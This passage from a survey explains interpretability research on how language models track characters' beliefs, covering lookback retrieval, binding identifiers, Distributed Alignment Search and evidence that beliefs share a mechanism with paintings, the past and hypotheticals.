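4. **Finding the word.** The last token now carries "second contents", which matches the same identifier at "coffee". Attention brings back the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

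Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of the same reference. One copy, the address, sits beside some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token that may need the payload. Attention then connects them. If h_t is the activation at the later token and h_s is the activation at an earlier one, the attention from t to s is proportional to

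exp((W_Q h_t) · (W_K h_s) / √d)

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the number of coordinates in each resulting vector. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical. They only need to give a large dot product after W_Q and W_K have transformed them.

This method is sensible for a model that reads from left to right. The story comes before the question about Bob or Carla, so the model can store both drinks with addresses and retrieve one when it reaches the question.

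### What a successful swap shows

The best evidence for this account is an interchange intervention between two stories, which makes the model give an answer it would not give for either story alone. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the correct answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". In the other, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the tea story into the same place in the original.

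When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation carried the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". The copied activation evidently carried something like "the first drink", and in the original story the first drink is beer. If it had carried the word "tea", or Carla's name, the model would not have answered "beer", which is Bob's drink.

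The researchers summarise each experiment with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the answer that their proposed algorithm predicts. With 80 successes in 80 attempts, a true rate below about 96% would be unlikely. The table lists the main swaps in Llama-3-70B:

| Activations replaced | Layers where the swap worked | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | after 56 | to the word from the other story |
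| Last token | 34–52 | to the drink in the other story's position |
| Both drinks, taken from a story with the sentences reversed | 33–38 | to the other drink |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | to the other drink |

The two swaps in the lower half of the table rule out some simpler explanations. Reversing the two sentences changes the order of the drinks but not the words, so the researchers could replace the activation at "beer" with another activation at "beer". The answer still changed, which means the activation carried more than the identity of the drink.

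Holding the drinks' activations fixed tests the idea of matching copies. When the researchers replaced the activations of the characters and containers and let the model's other activations change in response, the pointer and the address both changed but still matched, and the answer largely stayed the same. When the drinks were held fixed, the old addresses remained, so the new pointer matched the wrong one and the model gave the wrong drink. A model that passed "coffee" directly from Carla's sentence to the question would not behave this way.

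These results also don't depend on a flexible search for a subspace. The researchers trained a mask to pick out a subspace for each step, but copying the entire activation, which involves no training, worked too. In the Qwen model and the 405-billion-parameter Llama, they copied only whole activations and found the same sequence of steps.

These results do not show that the retrieved information is a belief, because Prakash and colleagues report the swaps only for questions about beliefs. If the same activations also controlled the answer to "What is in the cup?", the account would still be accurate, but it would describe how the model answers questions about the cup in general, not specifically questions about beliefs.

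### Retrieval in texts without minds

There is evidence that models use similar operations when nobody's perspective matters. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They propose that the model adds a binding identifier to both members of a pair. For attribute a in pair k, the activation is roughly f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents the country and b(k) identifies the pair. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, exchanging the identifiers of the two countries reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Exchanging the people's identifiers as well restored it to at least 97%. In a version with three people, identifiers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared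 with 88% for identifiers from the capitals task itself and about 31% for random directions. Since coloured shapes have no beliefs, this form of binding is not specific to minds. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used another method, so this form of binding isn't universal.

Models also don't rely on order alone to retrieve information. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models and ten binding tasks, and finds that retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models combine it with two other mechanisms, which the paper calls lexical and reflexive. A CausalToM story with two characters has no middle character, so it especially favours an account based on order. However, Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Qwen with three characters, as long as the story didn't specify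 who could see whom.

Entity tracking is a closer comparison, since it involves containers and their contents. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes Kim and Schuster's boxes task, which lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives 1 to 12 operations that change some of them. The model has to state what each box contains at the end. No one in the text has a point of view. The model can copy the original description of any box that the operations don't affect, so only the other boxes test whether it tracks changes.

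*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), an earlier paper led by Prakash, found that models doing entity tracking use a circuit that follows the position of the correct entity. Models given extra training in mathematics used mostly the same circuit and handled the positional information better. The circuit's use of position resembles the lookback account, in which the model first identifies the right drink by its place in the sequence and then retrieves the word.

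The model seems to perform similar operations in both tasks, but nobody has shown that it uses the same activations. To show this, researchers would have to copy a pointer from a story about boxes into one about Bob and Carla. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because pointers may not transfer even between two sets of belief stories.

This problem arose when Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM. In their example, the correct answer for Noor's story was "almond milk". They replaced the activation at the last token with one from an unrelated story whose answer was "thrilling plot", the first of its two options. When they did this between layers 33 and 51, the model switched to "oat milk", the first option in Noor's story. The model therefore seems to follow similar steps in both collections, and BigToM does contain false beliefs. But the subspaces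 that carried the pointer differed significantly between the two collections. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't explain the difference.

The BigToM result also suggests how the steering directions in earlier sections might work. BigToM stories usually introduce the old state before the new one, so a direction that pushed the pointer towards "first" would make the model favour the old state. This would improve its false-belief answers without changing how it represents Noor.

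### The visibility step

If Bob cannot see Carla, he knows only what he did himself, which was fill the bottle with beer. A model could answer every question in these stories by retrieving who filled which container. If Bob can see Carla, he also knows about the coffee, which he did not pour, so his own actions no longer account for everything he believes. The visibility step is therefore the best candidate for something specific to mental states.

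Stories that include statements about visibility also seem to be harder for models. Of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tested, 14 were less accurate on these stories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 72% to 31%, and the base version of Qwen2.5-14B from 87% to 43%. A model can therefore retrieve what Bob put in the bottle and still fail to work out what he saw. The difficulty may not lie in reasoning about minds, because these stories are also longer and require an additional inference.

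Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback. At the sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates a visibility identifier. One copy stays there as an address, another goes to the question as a pointer, and the match between them brings back information about Carla. To test this, they used two versions of a story that differed only in whether the character in question could see the other one act, and tried to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink:

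- Replacing the activations in the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23.
- Replacing those in the question and answer worked after layer 31.
- Replacing both sets worked from layer 10 onwards.

The researchers argue that a swap in only one place fails between layers 24 and 31 because the pointer and address no longer match. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the model copies the information directly from the visibility sentence to the question over several layers. Halfway through, each place would hold only part of what the model needed, so a swap would work only if it replaced both parts. The corresponding evidence for the binding step is stronger because the researchers held one copy fixed while changing the other.

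It is still unclear what the visibility step retrieves. It might retrieve Carla's ordering identifier, which the model could then use to find her drink. It might instead retrieve the identifier of the drink itself, or only a signal that Bob isn't ignorant, so that the model no longer answers "unknown". When two characters each fill one container, all three would lead the model to answer "coffee".

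The researchers tried to narrow this down by preventing the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences and then restoring the connection one layer at a time. Blocking Carla's action or the other visibility statement made the swap less successful, and it remained less successful when they restored the connections only after layer 15, by which time the characters' identifiers should have formed. They conclude that the step probably retrieves Carla's identifier, but describe this as speculation. A story with three characters would be more informative, because "Carla" and "the character who isn't Bob" would no longer refer to the same character. But none of the three models could consistently answer visibility questions with three characters, so the researchers had no reliable behaviour to trace.

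Even if the payload is Carla's identifier, the step may track access to information rather than belief. The restaurant could, for example, have two tills, with everything entered in the right one copied to the left one. To say what the left till has on record, a model would have to follow a link from one source to another, much as it does for Bob and Carla. The prompt's rule about observation could apply to tills almost word for word. Prakash and colleagues report no comparison with a case like this.

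Steele and colleagues confirm that the visibility step matters, since changing whom a character saw changed the model's answer in 99% of their cases. Their swap doesn't identify the payload either, though. Their experiments also show that a model doesn't always need this step to attribute a belief. When a text states that Anna believes the cup is blue, the model's answer barely depends on what she could see. The visibility step is therefore one way for a model to work out a belief, and probably not where it represents beliefs in general.

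### A small set of sensitive weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this ability in the model's weights instead of its activations. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, they report that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, substantially reduces its scores on theory-of-mind tasks. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published a version of the study in August 2025.

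Their measure of sensitivity is the average squared gradient. If ℓ_j is the model's error on the answer to story j, the sensitivity of weight θ_i is

s_i = (1/n) Σ_j (∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i)²

A weight is sensitive if small changes to it have a large effect on the error. The researchers selected the most sensitive weights, removed from that selection any that were also highly sensitive on ordinary web text, and set the remaining selected weights to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. They repeated this with different numbers of weights and reported the version that reduced theory-of-mind performance most, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is.

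The test included false-belief stories and true-belief controls. In one false-belief story, James leaves his keys in a drawer and Linda moves them while he is out. In one of the controls, Linda calls him and tells him she moved them. Jamali and colleagues' printed examples include no story like this control, in which a character misses the event but ends up with a true belief.

If the selected weights were specific to false beliefs, changing them should damage the controls much less. The averages below, worked out from Wu and colleagues' published scores, show that this is true of some models but not in general:

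| Model | False-belief stories, before → after | True-belief controls, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% → 26% | 63% → 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78% → 80% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% → 39% | 73% → 51% |
| Average of 14 models with rotary encoding | 41% → 32% | 63% → 50% |

Llama-3-8B fits the idea well, but its instruction-trained version shows the opposite pattern. Across all 14 models, both kinds of score fell by about a fifth. The controls are also belief questions, so the weights could still matter for all kinds of belief questions.

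The effects on other abilities make that unlikely. The models became worse at repeating a passage they had just received, especially a long one, and most of them scored lower on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose 21%, from 6.14 to 7.46, though Wu and colleagues describe the effect on general text prediction as marginal. MMLU scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics and less in global facts and high school mathematics. The researchers take this as a sign that the weights matter most for abilities related to theory of mind. But business ethics questions also tend to include longer descriptions of a situation, so a general problem with following the text would explain the pattern too.

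The proposed cause is just as general. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the vectors W_Q h_t and W_K h_s by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the coordinates where these models' activations are strongest. Changing these weights altered how much attention went to the first token of the text, which normally absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, this shifted more than 30% of the attention patterns the researchers checked.

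This kind of damage could disrupt any lookback, whether the text was about Bob's beliefs or the contents of a box. It doesn't mean the weights store ordering identifiers, which are a different kind of positional information. Feng and Steinhardt changed the encoded positions of names and countries, and the model still paired them correctly.

Wu and colleagues also tested Jamba, which has a different architecture and no rotary encoding. Its average score rose from 62% to 63%, which they take as support for the link to rotary encoding. But Jamba differs from the other models in many ways, and it is the only one of its kind in the study.

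To test for specificity, they changed the same number of randomly chosen weights, which had almost no effect. This is a weak comparison because the selected weights in the attention matrices were unusually large. Replacing them with an average changed them a lot, while a typical random weight is probably close to the average already. Weights selected for their sensitivity to factual questions about the same stories would have made a better control.

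The study shows that theory-of-mind answers depend on the selected weights, but so do many other answers. Popular accounts claim more than these results support. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* describes a small, specialised subset of parameters that performs theory-of-mind reasoning. In a Stevens Institute of Technology release, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs".

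### Can general machinery represent a belief?

A model can represent beliefs even if it uses general-purpose retrieval to find them. A company database may use one search function for salaries and birthdays, but a salary query still returns a salary. Similarly, a model can use ordering identifiers for shapes, boxes and people, and still represent what Bob believes when it retrieves "coffee" to answer a question about him. On this view, the role of the retrieved information matters. In CausalToM, that information depends on which character the question names and what that character could see, and it controls the answer about that character's belief. Steele and colleagues make the narrower claim that the believer is one component of the address, not a label for a separate context such as "Bob's version of events".

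The opposing argument is that the word "belief" adds nothing to the explanation. One could describe the model as retrieving whatever the text links to Bob or to anyone Bob can observe. This description predicts every answer in the table of questions about Bob and Carla without mentioning a mental state. It would also predict answers about the two tills if the same mechanism handled them.

The two descriptions differ when characters can acquire beliefs in other ways. Bob might hear about the coffee from a waiter, smell it, or infer it from seeing Carla with an empty jar of coffee beans. A rule about observation doesn't cover these cases, so the retrieval account would need a new rule for each. If a model combined all these routes into one internal state that controlled both what Bob says and what he does, "what Bob believes" would be the simplest description of that state. The label would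 only be a convenient name for several separate mechanisms if each route had its own. The different subspaces for CausalToM and BigToM count somewhat against a single common state, but both datasets are mostly about what a character saw, and nobody has yet traced the other routes in comparable detail.

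## One mechanism for beliefs, pictures, the past and hypotheticals

To answer questions about the text "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red," a language model has to keep track of two colours for one cup and give the right one each time. The same problem arises with a cup that is blue in a painting, was blue yesterday, or would be blue if things were different. A model could have a separate mechanism for each of these frames or one for all of them. Comparing average activity in belief and photograph stories can't show which is true, because the comparison hides whatever the two kinds of story share.

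In two preprints from July 2026, Steele and colleagues look for the part of an activation that controls the answer for one frame, then test whether it also controls the answer for another. They conclude that models use one mechanism for all these frames, with no special role for belief. Their evidence is strong for the part of the mechanism that holds the colours but weaker for the part that selects between them, because the tests across frames gave the model only one alternative to reality at a time.

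### Learning which part of an activation to swap

Both preprints use Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS finds a subspace for an interchange intervention, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which units to copy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two units mixes both inputs. Copying one unit from another run gives the wrong answer. If the researcher first rotates the activation back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds one input, and copying a coordinate gives the right answer. DAS learns a suitable rotation from examples.

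For Anna's cup, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Take a base text in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and a donor text in which she believes it is green.
2. Run both through the model and record their activations, h and h_donor, at the same layer and token.
3. Replace h with h + UUᵀ(h_donor − h), where the columns of U define the subspace.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how much probability it gives to "green".
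5. Adjust U to raise that probability, and repeat with many other pairs.
6. Test the final U on pairs that played no part in the training.

The model itself stays frozen, so only U changes. U has k columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, which makes UUᵀ the projection P from the first section. If y_i is the answer that the swap should produce for pair i, training minimises

L(U) = −Σ log p(y_i | base text i, with h_i + UUᵀ(h_donor,i − h_i) in place of h_i)

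The researcher has to choose the size, k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out that this normally takes a manual search and proposes a version of DAS that learns k as well.

Swapping even a random subspace can change some answers, so a random subspace of the same size provides a floor. To measure transfer from one frame to another, the researchers use an index:

T = (f_cross − f_random) / (f_own − f_random)

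f_cross is how often the subspace changes the answer for a frame it was not trained on, f_own is how often it does so for the frame it was trained on, and f_random is the random baseline. An index of 0 means the subspace changes answers for the other frame no more often than the random baseline, and 1 means it changes them as often as for its own frame.

A subspace can fully control a model's answers without our knowing what it encodes. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to a model that judged whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". They found a subspace that controlled the judgement perfectly and seemed to encode the relation between the words. But they could divide it almost perfectly into two smaller subspaces, one for each word, so the model had stored the two words rather than their relation. A subspace that fully controls answers about Anna could likewise encode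 something other than her belief.

### The value slot and the router

In the first preprint, Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on answers about what a character believes and another on answers about reality. Both were at the token that gives the colour. They then applied each subspace to the other kind of answer, using models from three families:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
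|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between belief and reality at the colour token | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Largest cross effect between routers | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In the first row, a subspace trained on one kind of answer controlled the other nearly as well, compared with a random floor of about 0.03. The preprint's text gives a range of 89 to 95%, which leaves out the OLMo-2 average. The result held at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and in the 14-billion-parameter version with materials instead of colours. The researchers call this subspace a value slot because it holds an attributed value but does not control whether that value belongs to Anna's belief or to reality.

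This slot is clearly not specific to belief, but a belief-only subspace would have been more surprising at this location. The activation at the word "blue" has to encode the word's identity, and the model could use that information to answer any question whose answer comes from that word.

The same token also carries information about the frame. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe distinguished colour words in belief clauses from those in reality clauses with 100% accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28. Swapping the value subspace at this token changed the colour but not the choice of frame. The probe's accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model stores each colour with a belief or reality label and uses that label to answer.

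The probe succeeds from the first layer, so it may be picking up a simple signal. In "Anna believes the cup is blue", attention can copy a trace of "believes" into the activation for "blue" almost immediately.

The model may still use that trace. To answer a question about Anna, it needs something in its activations that distinguishes her colour from the real one. The trace could be part of the address that the model looks for at the question, as in the lookbacks of the previous section. The finding that the slot has no frame label therefore applies only to the value subspace, not to everything stored at the colour word. Testing the trace's role would require swapping it between the two colour words while leaving the colours in place.

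The choice of frame shows up at the last token of the question. Suppose the model reads that Anna believes a red cup is blue, and then has to complete "The cup is". It usually gives the real colour, red. The researchers take a second text, called an anchor, in which someone believes something about a different object and colour, for example that a bowl is green. They copy a small part of the anchor's activation into the cup question. The model should answer "green" if that part carries a colour, or "blue" if it carries an instruction to use the belief.

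The answer was always the equivalent of "blue", never the anchor's colour. An anchor about reality had the opposite effect on questions that would normally get the believed colour. The researchers call the subspaces that produce these effects "routers". Each model had no failures on 90 test items, so its true success rate is probably above 96%.

They also swapped the two routers, using the one for switching to belief to switch to reality and vice versa. Little of the effect remained, as the second row of the table shows. All the cross effects they report, including those in further Qwen models, were below 0.30. Before testing Mistral and OLMo-2, though not before testing Qwen, they had set this as their limit for calling the routers separate. The routers were also nearly perpendicular.

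This looks like two mechanisms, one for selecting each frame, rather than a single switch. But the experiments on one router started from questions normally answered with the real colour, and those on the other started from questions normally answered with the believed colour. Some of the separation might come from this difference in questions rather than from the frames.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a belief router trained on "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not depend on the word "believes". The researchers did not check this in other models.

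### Stated beliefs and beliefs the model works out

A text can state what Anna believes or leave the reader to infer it from what she saw. Steele and colleagues call the first an asserted belief and the second a derived belief. Derived beliefs are closer to the false-belief task, where the reader has to infer that Sean thinks the book is in the box.

In the derived cases, two people paint an object in different colours and the observer sees only one of them. Switching which painter she saw changed the model's answer about her belief between 98.5% and 99.5% of the time in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Mistral-7B. When the text stated her belief, a clause about what she could see made no difference in Qwen and changed only 5% of answers in Mistral.

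The researchers also combined the two kinds of belief in a test of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, whose activations they could not examine. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then said that somebody repainted it. When the character could see the repainting, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. When she could not, it gave the stated colour 84% of the time. When the text restated the belief after a visible repainting, the model always gave the stated colour. A model that named the last colour it had read would have failed when the character could not see the repainting.

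Inside the models, stated and derived beliefs share much of the value slot. In Qwen2.5-14B, transfer was 0.74 from stated to derived beliefs and 0.79 in the other direction, and the two subspaces shared about three dimensions. Transfer differed more by direction in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (0.47 from stated to derived, 0.89 in the other direction).

This partly answers the previous section's question of whether different ways of acquiring a belief lead to the same internal state. Two of them seem to converge on a value slot, but the model also uses that slot to answer questions about reality. If anything in this account is specific to beliefs, it is more likely to be the step that works out what Anna saw, or the router that selects her view. The visibility experiment changed only the text, so it shows that the model works out what Anna saw, but not where in the model this happens.

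### From one frame to nine

In the companion preprint, Steele and colleagues compared belief with eight other frames: a painting, a movie, a dream, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical, a possibility ("might") and reported speech. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

The researchers first used probes on texts that gave an object one colour in reality and another in a frame such as a painting, then mentioned the object again. Probes on Qwen's activation at that later mention identified the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. For all nine frames, accuracy for the frame's colour was between 89% and 95%. It fell to between 69% and 84% when the researchers used four wordings for each frame.

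A further test showed that the signal was not only about colour. The researchers took a direction that distinguished "in the movie" from "in reality" for some properties, such as a person's hair or wealth, and applied it to others, such as height. It distinguished the two correctly 83% of the time in Qwen and 89% in Pythia.

They then used DAS to find the directions that control the answer. In Qwen, a single learned direction made the model give the alternative colour on 88% of new items. Two directions raised this to 97%, and four to 100%. A random direction reached 58%, as did the difference between average activations, a direction many steering experiments use.

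Adding a direction worked no better than swapping it. The steering vector switched 48% of answers, while each of 20 random directions of the same length switched between 16% and 58%. This is another reason to be cautious about steering results that lack a random-vector comparison, such as Chulo and Joshi's.

In the main test, the researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace at the question on one frame and applied it unchanged to the others. It used five of the frame types, including belief, the hypothetical, the past and the painting. For example, a subspace trained on "if things were different, the flower would be white" also controlled answers about "Alice believes the flower is green" and "yesterday the flower was blue".

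| Model | Answers switched on other frames | Transfer index | Range over three training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | about 92% | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

Each subspace switched every answer for its own frame, and random subspaces switched between 28% and 38% of answers. For example, a subspace that switches 83% of answers on other frames, with a floor of 37%, scores (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73.

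The researchers decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as evidence of a single causal mechanism. All three models' averages meet this threshold, but Qwen and Falcon3 each had at least one training run below it, so Pythia's result is the most convincing.

Four-dimensional subspaces gave indices between 0.71 and 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a large subspace. Subspaces trained on the past also switched 81 to 90% of answers about the future, which their training had not included. The main exception was subspaces trained on paintings, which transferred less well than the others in all three models.

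Similar directions turned out to be a poor guide to shared control. Falcon3's directions for different frames were the most alike of the three models, but its transfer index was the lowest. (Steele and colleagues say in their web overview that its directions shared the least, which contradicts the figures in the preprint.)

### Is belief separate from the other frames?

Formal semantics, which studies meaning using logic, treats belief as an unusual context. If Anna's neighbour is secretly a famous author, Anna may believe that the author is rich without believing that her neighbour is. But a photograph of the neighbour is a photograph of the author whether or not anyone knows they are the same person. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead described beliefs, pictures, times and hypotheticals as "mental spaces" that language sets up in the same general way.

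To see which account fits the models, Steele and colleagues sorted the nine frames into four classes: belief and reported speech; hypotheticals and possibilities; the past and yesterday; and paintings, movies and dreams. They trained probes to distinguish a frame from reality and tested them on other frames. Accuracy was 89 to 92% within a class and 53 to 76% between classes. Probes transferred between belief and the hypothetical at least as well as between classes in general. The DAS subspaces gave a similar result. In every model, transfer between belief and the hypothetical or modal frames was slightly above the average between classes.

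The researchers conclude that the models do not give belief a special boundary, and their data support this. Belief still has a boundary, since its signal differs from the signals for the past or a painting about as much as those differ from each other. Some of what the probes detect is specific to the class that contains belief, under the graded notion of specificity from the first section.

It is unclear what unites that class. Belief and reported speech both normally involve a person, as in "Alice believes" and "Alice said", so the class may reflect the presence of a person rather than a mental state. Brain researchers faced the same ambiguity and used stories about people's appearance to resolve it.

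The texts also never swap one name for another, as the example of the neighbour and the author does. The researchers say they tested only whether the signals for the frames are organised around the logical property that makes belief unusual, not the property itself.

### One alternative to reality at a time

The transfer results are evidence against a completely separate mechanism for stated beliefs, because its subspace should have had little effect on answers about paintings or the past. But they are compatible with a mechanism that is partly shared and partly specific to belief.

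Suppose the activation at the question contains two signals. One, g, specifies whether the answer should come from reality or another frame. The other, s, specifies which other frame to use. When a text contains only reality and Anna's belief, g alone determines the answer. DAS can gain full control of the answer by finding g, and its objective does not reward including s. The resulting subspace will transfer to paintings and the past because g works the same way for them.

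If the text also described a painting of the cup, g could rule out the real colour, but the model would need s to choose between Anna's colour and the painted one. The cross-frame tests therefore measure how much of the signal for leaving reality the frames share. They don't show that a model lacks a separate signal for belief.

Steele and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that frames that depart from reality share a mechanism, while the separate routers in the first preprint distinguish one such frame from reality. They leave open whether the routers for two such frames, like a belief and a painting, would also separate when tested against each other.

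The closest evidence comes from compound frames. In "Anna used to believe the cup was blue", the value belongs to a past belief, which may differ from both her present belief and reality. The researchers trained separate subspaces for a compound and for the simpler frame it builds on, again at the value and at the question:

| Compound | Transfer at the value | Cross effects between routers |
|---|---|---|
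| Past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.885 | 0.00 and 0.02 |
| Painting inside a belief | 0.97 | 0.00 and 0.02 |

All cases share the value slot, but the routers hardly affect each other. Past and present beliefs both differ from reality, so g can't distinguish them. This confirms that models have signals for choosing between at least some non-actual frames, and that DAS finds them when the task requires that choice.

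Beliefs about beliefs follow the same pattern, though each half of the result comes from a single model. In one Qwen model, answers about what one character thinks another believes used nearly the same value slot as answers about ordinary beliefs. In another, the two kinds of belief had separate routers.

The compounds show that the router DAS finds depends on the alternatives in the text, so a comparison in which reality is the only alternative can't establish that two frames share a router. This doesn't mean that belief and painting must also have separate routers. The researchers point out that training a subspace to distinguish a compound from its simpler frame isolates whatever the compound adds. For past and present belief, that may be little more than tense.

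Models also confuse some compounds. When a text says both that X might believe the cup is blue and that X actually believes it is red, models often report the actual belief when asked about the possible one. The researchers exclude this case from their account of how models build new frames.

### Small models and derived beliefs

The cross-frame router tests used models with about 3 billion parameters and beliefs stated in the text. "Alice believes the flower is green" and "In the painting, the flower is green" both give the colour outright. A model can answer questions about either sentence by finding the right clause, which requires no knowledge of how people form beliefs.

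The first preprint suggests that these models would have struggled with anything harder. Without worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter models it tested did not reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. Qwen2.5-3B favoured the last colour mentioned, Pythia relied on it entirely, and Falcon3 was unreliable. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3B model reached 87%, so part of the problem was eliciting an ability it already had. Even with the examples, the model failed at the harder task of keeping a belief separate from a conflicting reality, and its answers depended more on the order of the colours.

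If a model rarely derives beliefs correctly, we can't learn much from its internals about whether deriving them involves something special. These models might therefore lack a special boundary for belief because they can't yet derive beliefs reliably.

One result from Steele and colleagues bears on this objection. In Qwen2.5-14B, they trained a subspace on beliefs that the model had to derive, then applied it to colours in pictures, which the model also had to derive by working out which of two sources a picture depicts. The subspace's control was almost complete, at 0.996. More generally, a subspace transferred better to another frame when both values were stated or both were derived (0.88) than when one was stated and the other derived (0.72). Almost all of this difference came from the derived values.

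This is the best evidence that derived beliefs, and not only stated ones, use a general mechanism. It shows that a larger model does not need separate storage for the colour it infers from Anna's point of view. However, the researchers made these swaps at the value slot, where even a belief and a real colour share a subspace, so strong transfer there is weak evidence about how the model works out what Anna saw or later selects her view. The resemblance between derived values across frames is more informative, but it could arise because both tasks involve picking one of two colours according to a condition stated elsewhere in the text. The 0.996 figure also comes from a single model.

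All these experiments measured which colour the model reported. The companion preprint suggests that their conclusions might not hold for what the model infers from that colour. In one task, blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained on the colour switched every report of the colour but never changed who got the object. A subspace trained on the recipient switched every recipient but only 32% of the colours. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the colour subspace also changed 49% of the recipients.

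For beliefs, the equivalent inference would be predicting where Sean will look for his book from where he thinks it is. The evidence for a shared mechanism covers only how a model reports his belief, and the model might use a different subspace to predict his action.

### How far to trust a learned subspace

The first section raised the worry that a search for a subspace may succeed only because the search is flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make this worry precise in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that researchers can match any network to any algorithm for the same task if they can use any invertible transformation of the activations, instead of only rotations. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs give different activations, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network solves the task.

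Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". They matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a sufficiently flexible transformation, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time. With linear transformations, accuracy rose with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

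Steele and colleagues use only linear subspaces, with eight dimensions or fewer for their routers, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their results. But linear searches can also find accidental structure. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks whose inputs had 16 dimensions. It failed on small networks but did increasingly well as the hidden layer became orders of magnitude larger than the input. Language model activations have thousands of coordinates.

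A random subspace controls for the number of dimensions but not for the search, because it hasn't been trained. Running DAS on an untrained copy of the same model would be a stricter baseline. Transfer to other frames makes an accidental pattern in the belief items a less likely explanation, since such a pattern would be unlikely to control answers about yesterday as well. The anchors also help rule out a subspace that merely carried the anchor's colour, because it would have produced that colour.

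In the most useful safeguard, the researchers made no swap but removed a router's subspace from the model's ordinary activations and checked its answers. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding drops were from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%. The models tended to give the colour from the other frame instead. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect. The models therefore seem to rely on these directions when nobody intervenes, which makes it less likely that DAS found a pathway they don't normally use.

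In one check, the researchers copied a belief anchor into questions that would already get the believed colour. This should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. They think the anchor texts produce slightly unusual activations there. Mistral kept the right answer in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for a random subspace, a difference too small to be informative.

The texts cover a narrow range, mostly the colours of a few objects, in short sentences written for the experiments. The painting router kept working when the researchers reworded "in the painting" using "shows", "depicts" or "according to", but they have not tried ordinary prose. Results for the smaller models also depend on the test items. Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' own accuracy standard on only one of five sets of belief and reality questions, while the 14-billion-parameter version met it on all five.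 The replications in other model families come from the same team, and Steele and colleagues call their overview of the two preprints a working draft.

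## Belief sensitivity and story understanding across models and training

The experiments so far examine the internals of a few models. Another approach is to give the same stories to many models, or to one model at many points in its training, and compare answers about beliefs with answers about everything else. If a model could answer questions about every event in Sean's story but not about where he thinks his book is, attributing a belief would seem to take more than a general understanding of the story. Psychologists call this understanding a situation model, which is a reader's representation of the people, objects, places and events that a text describes.

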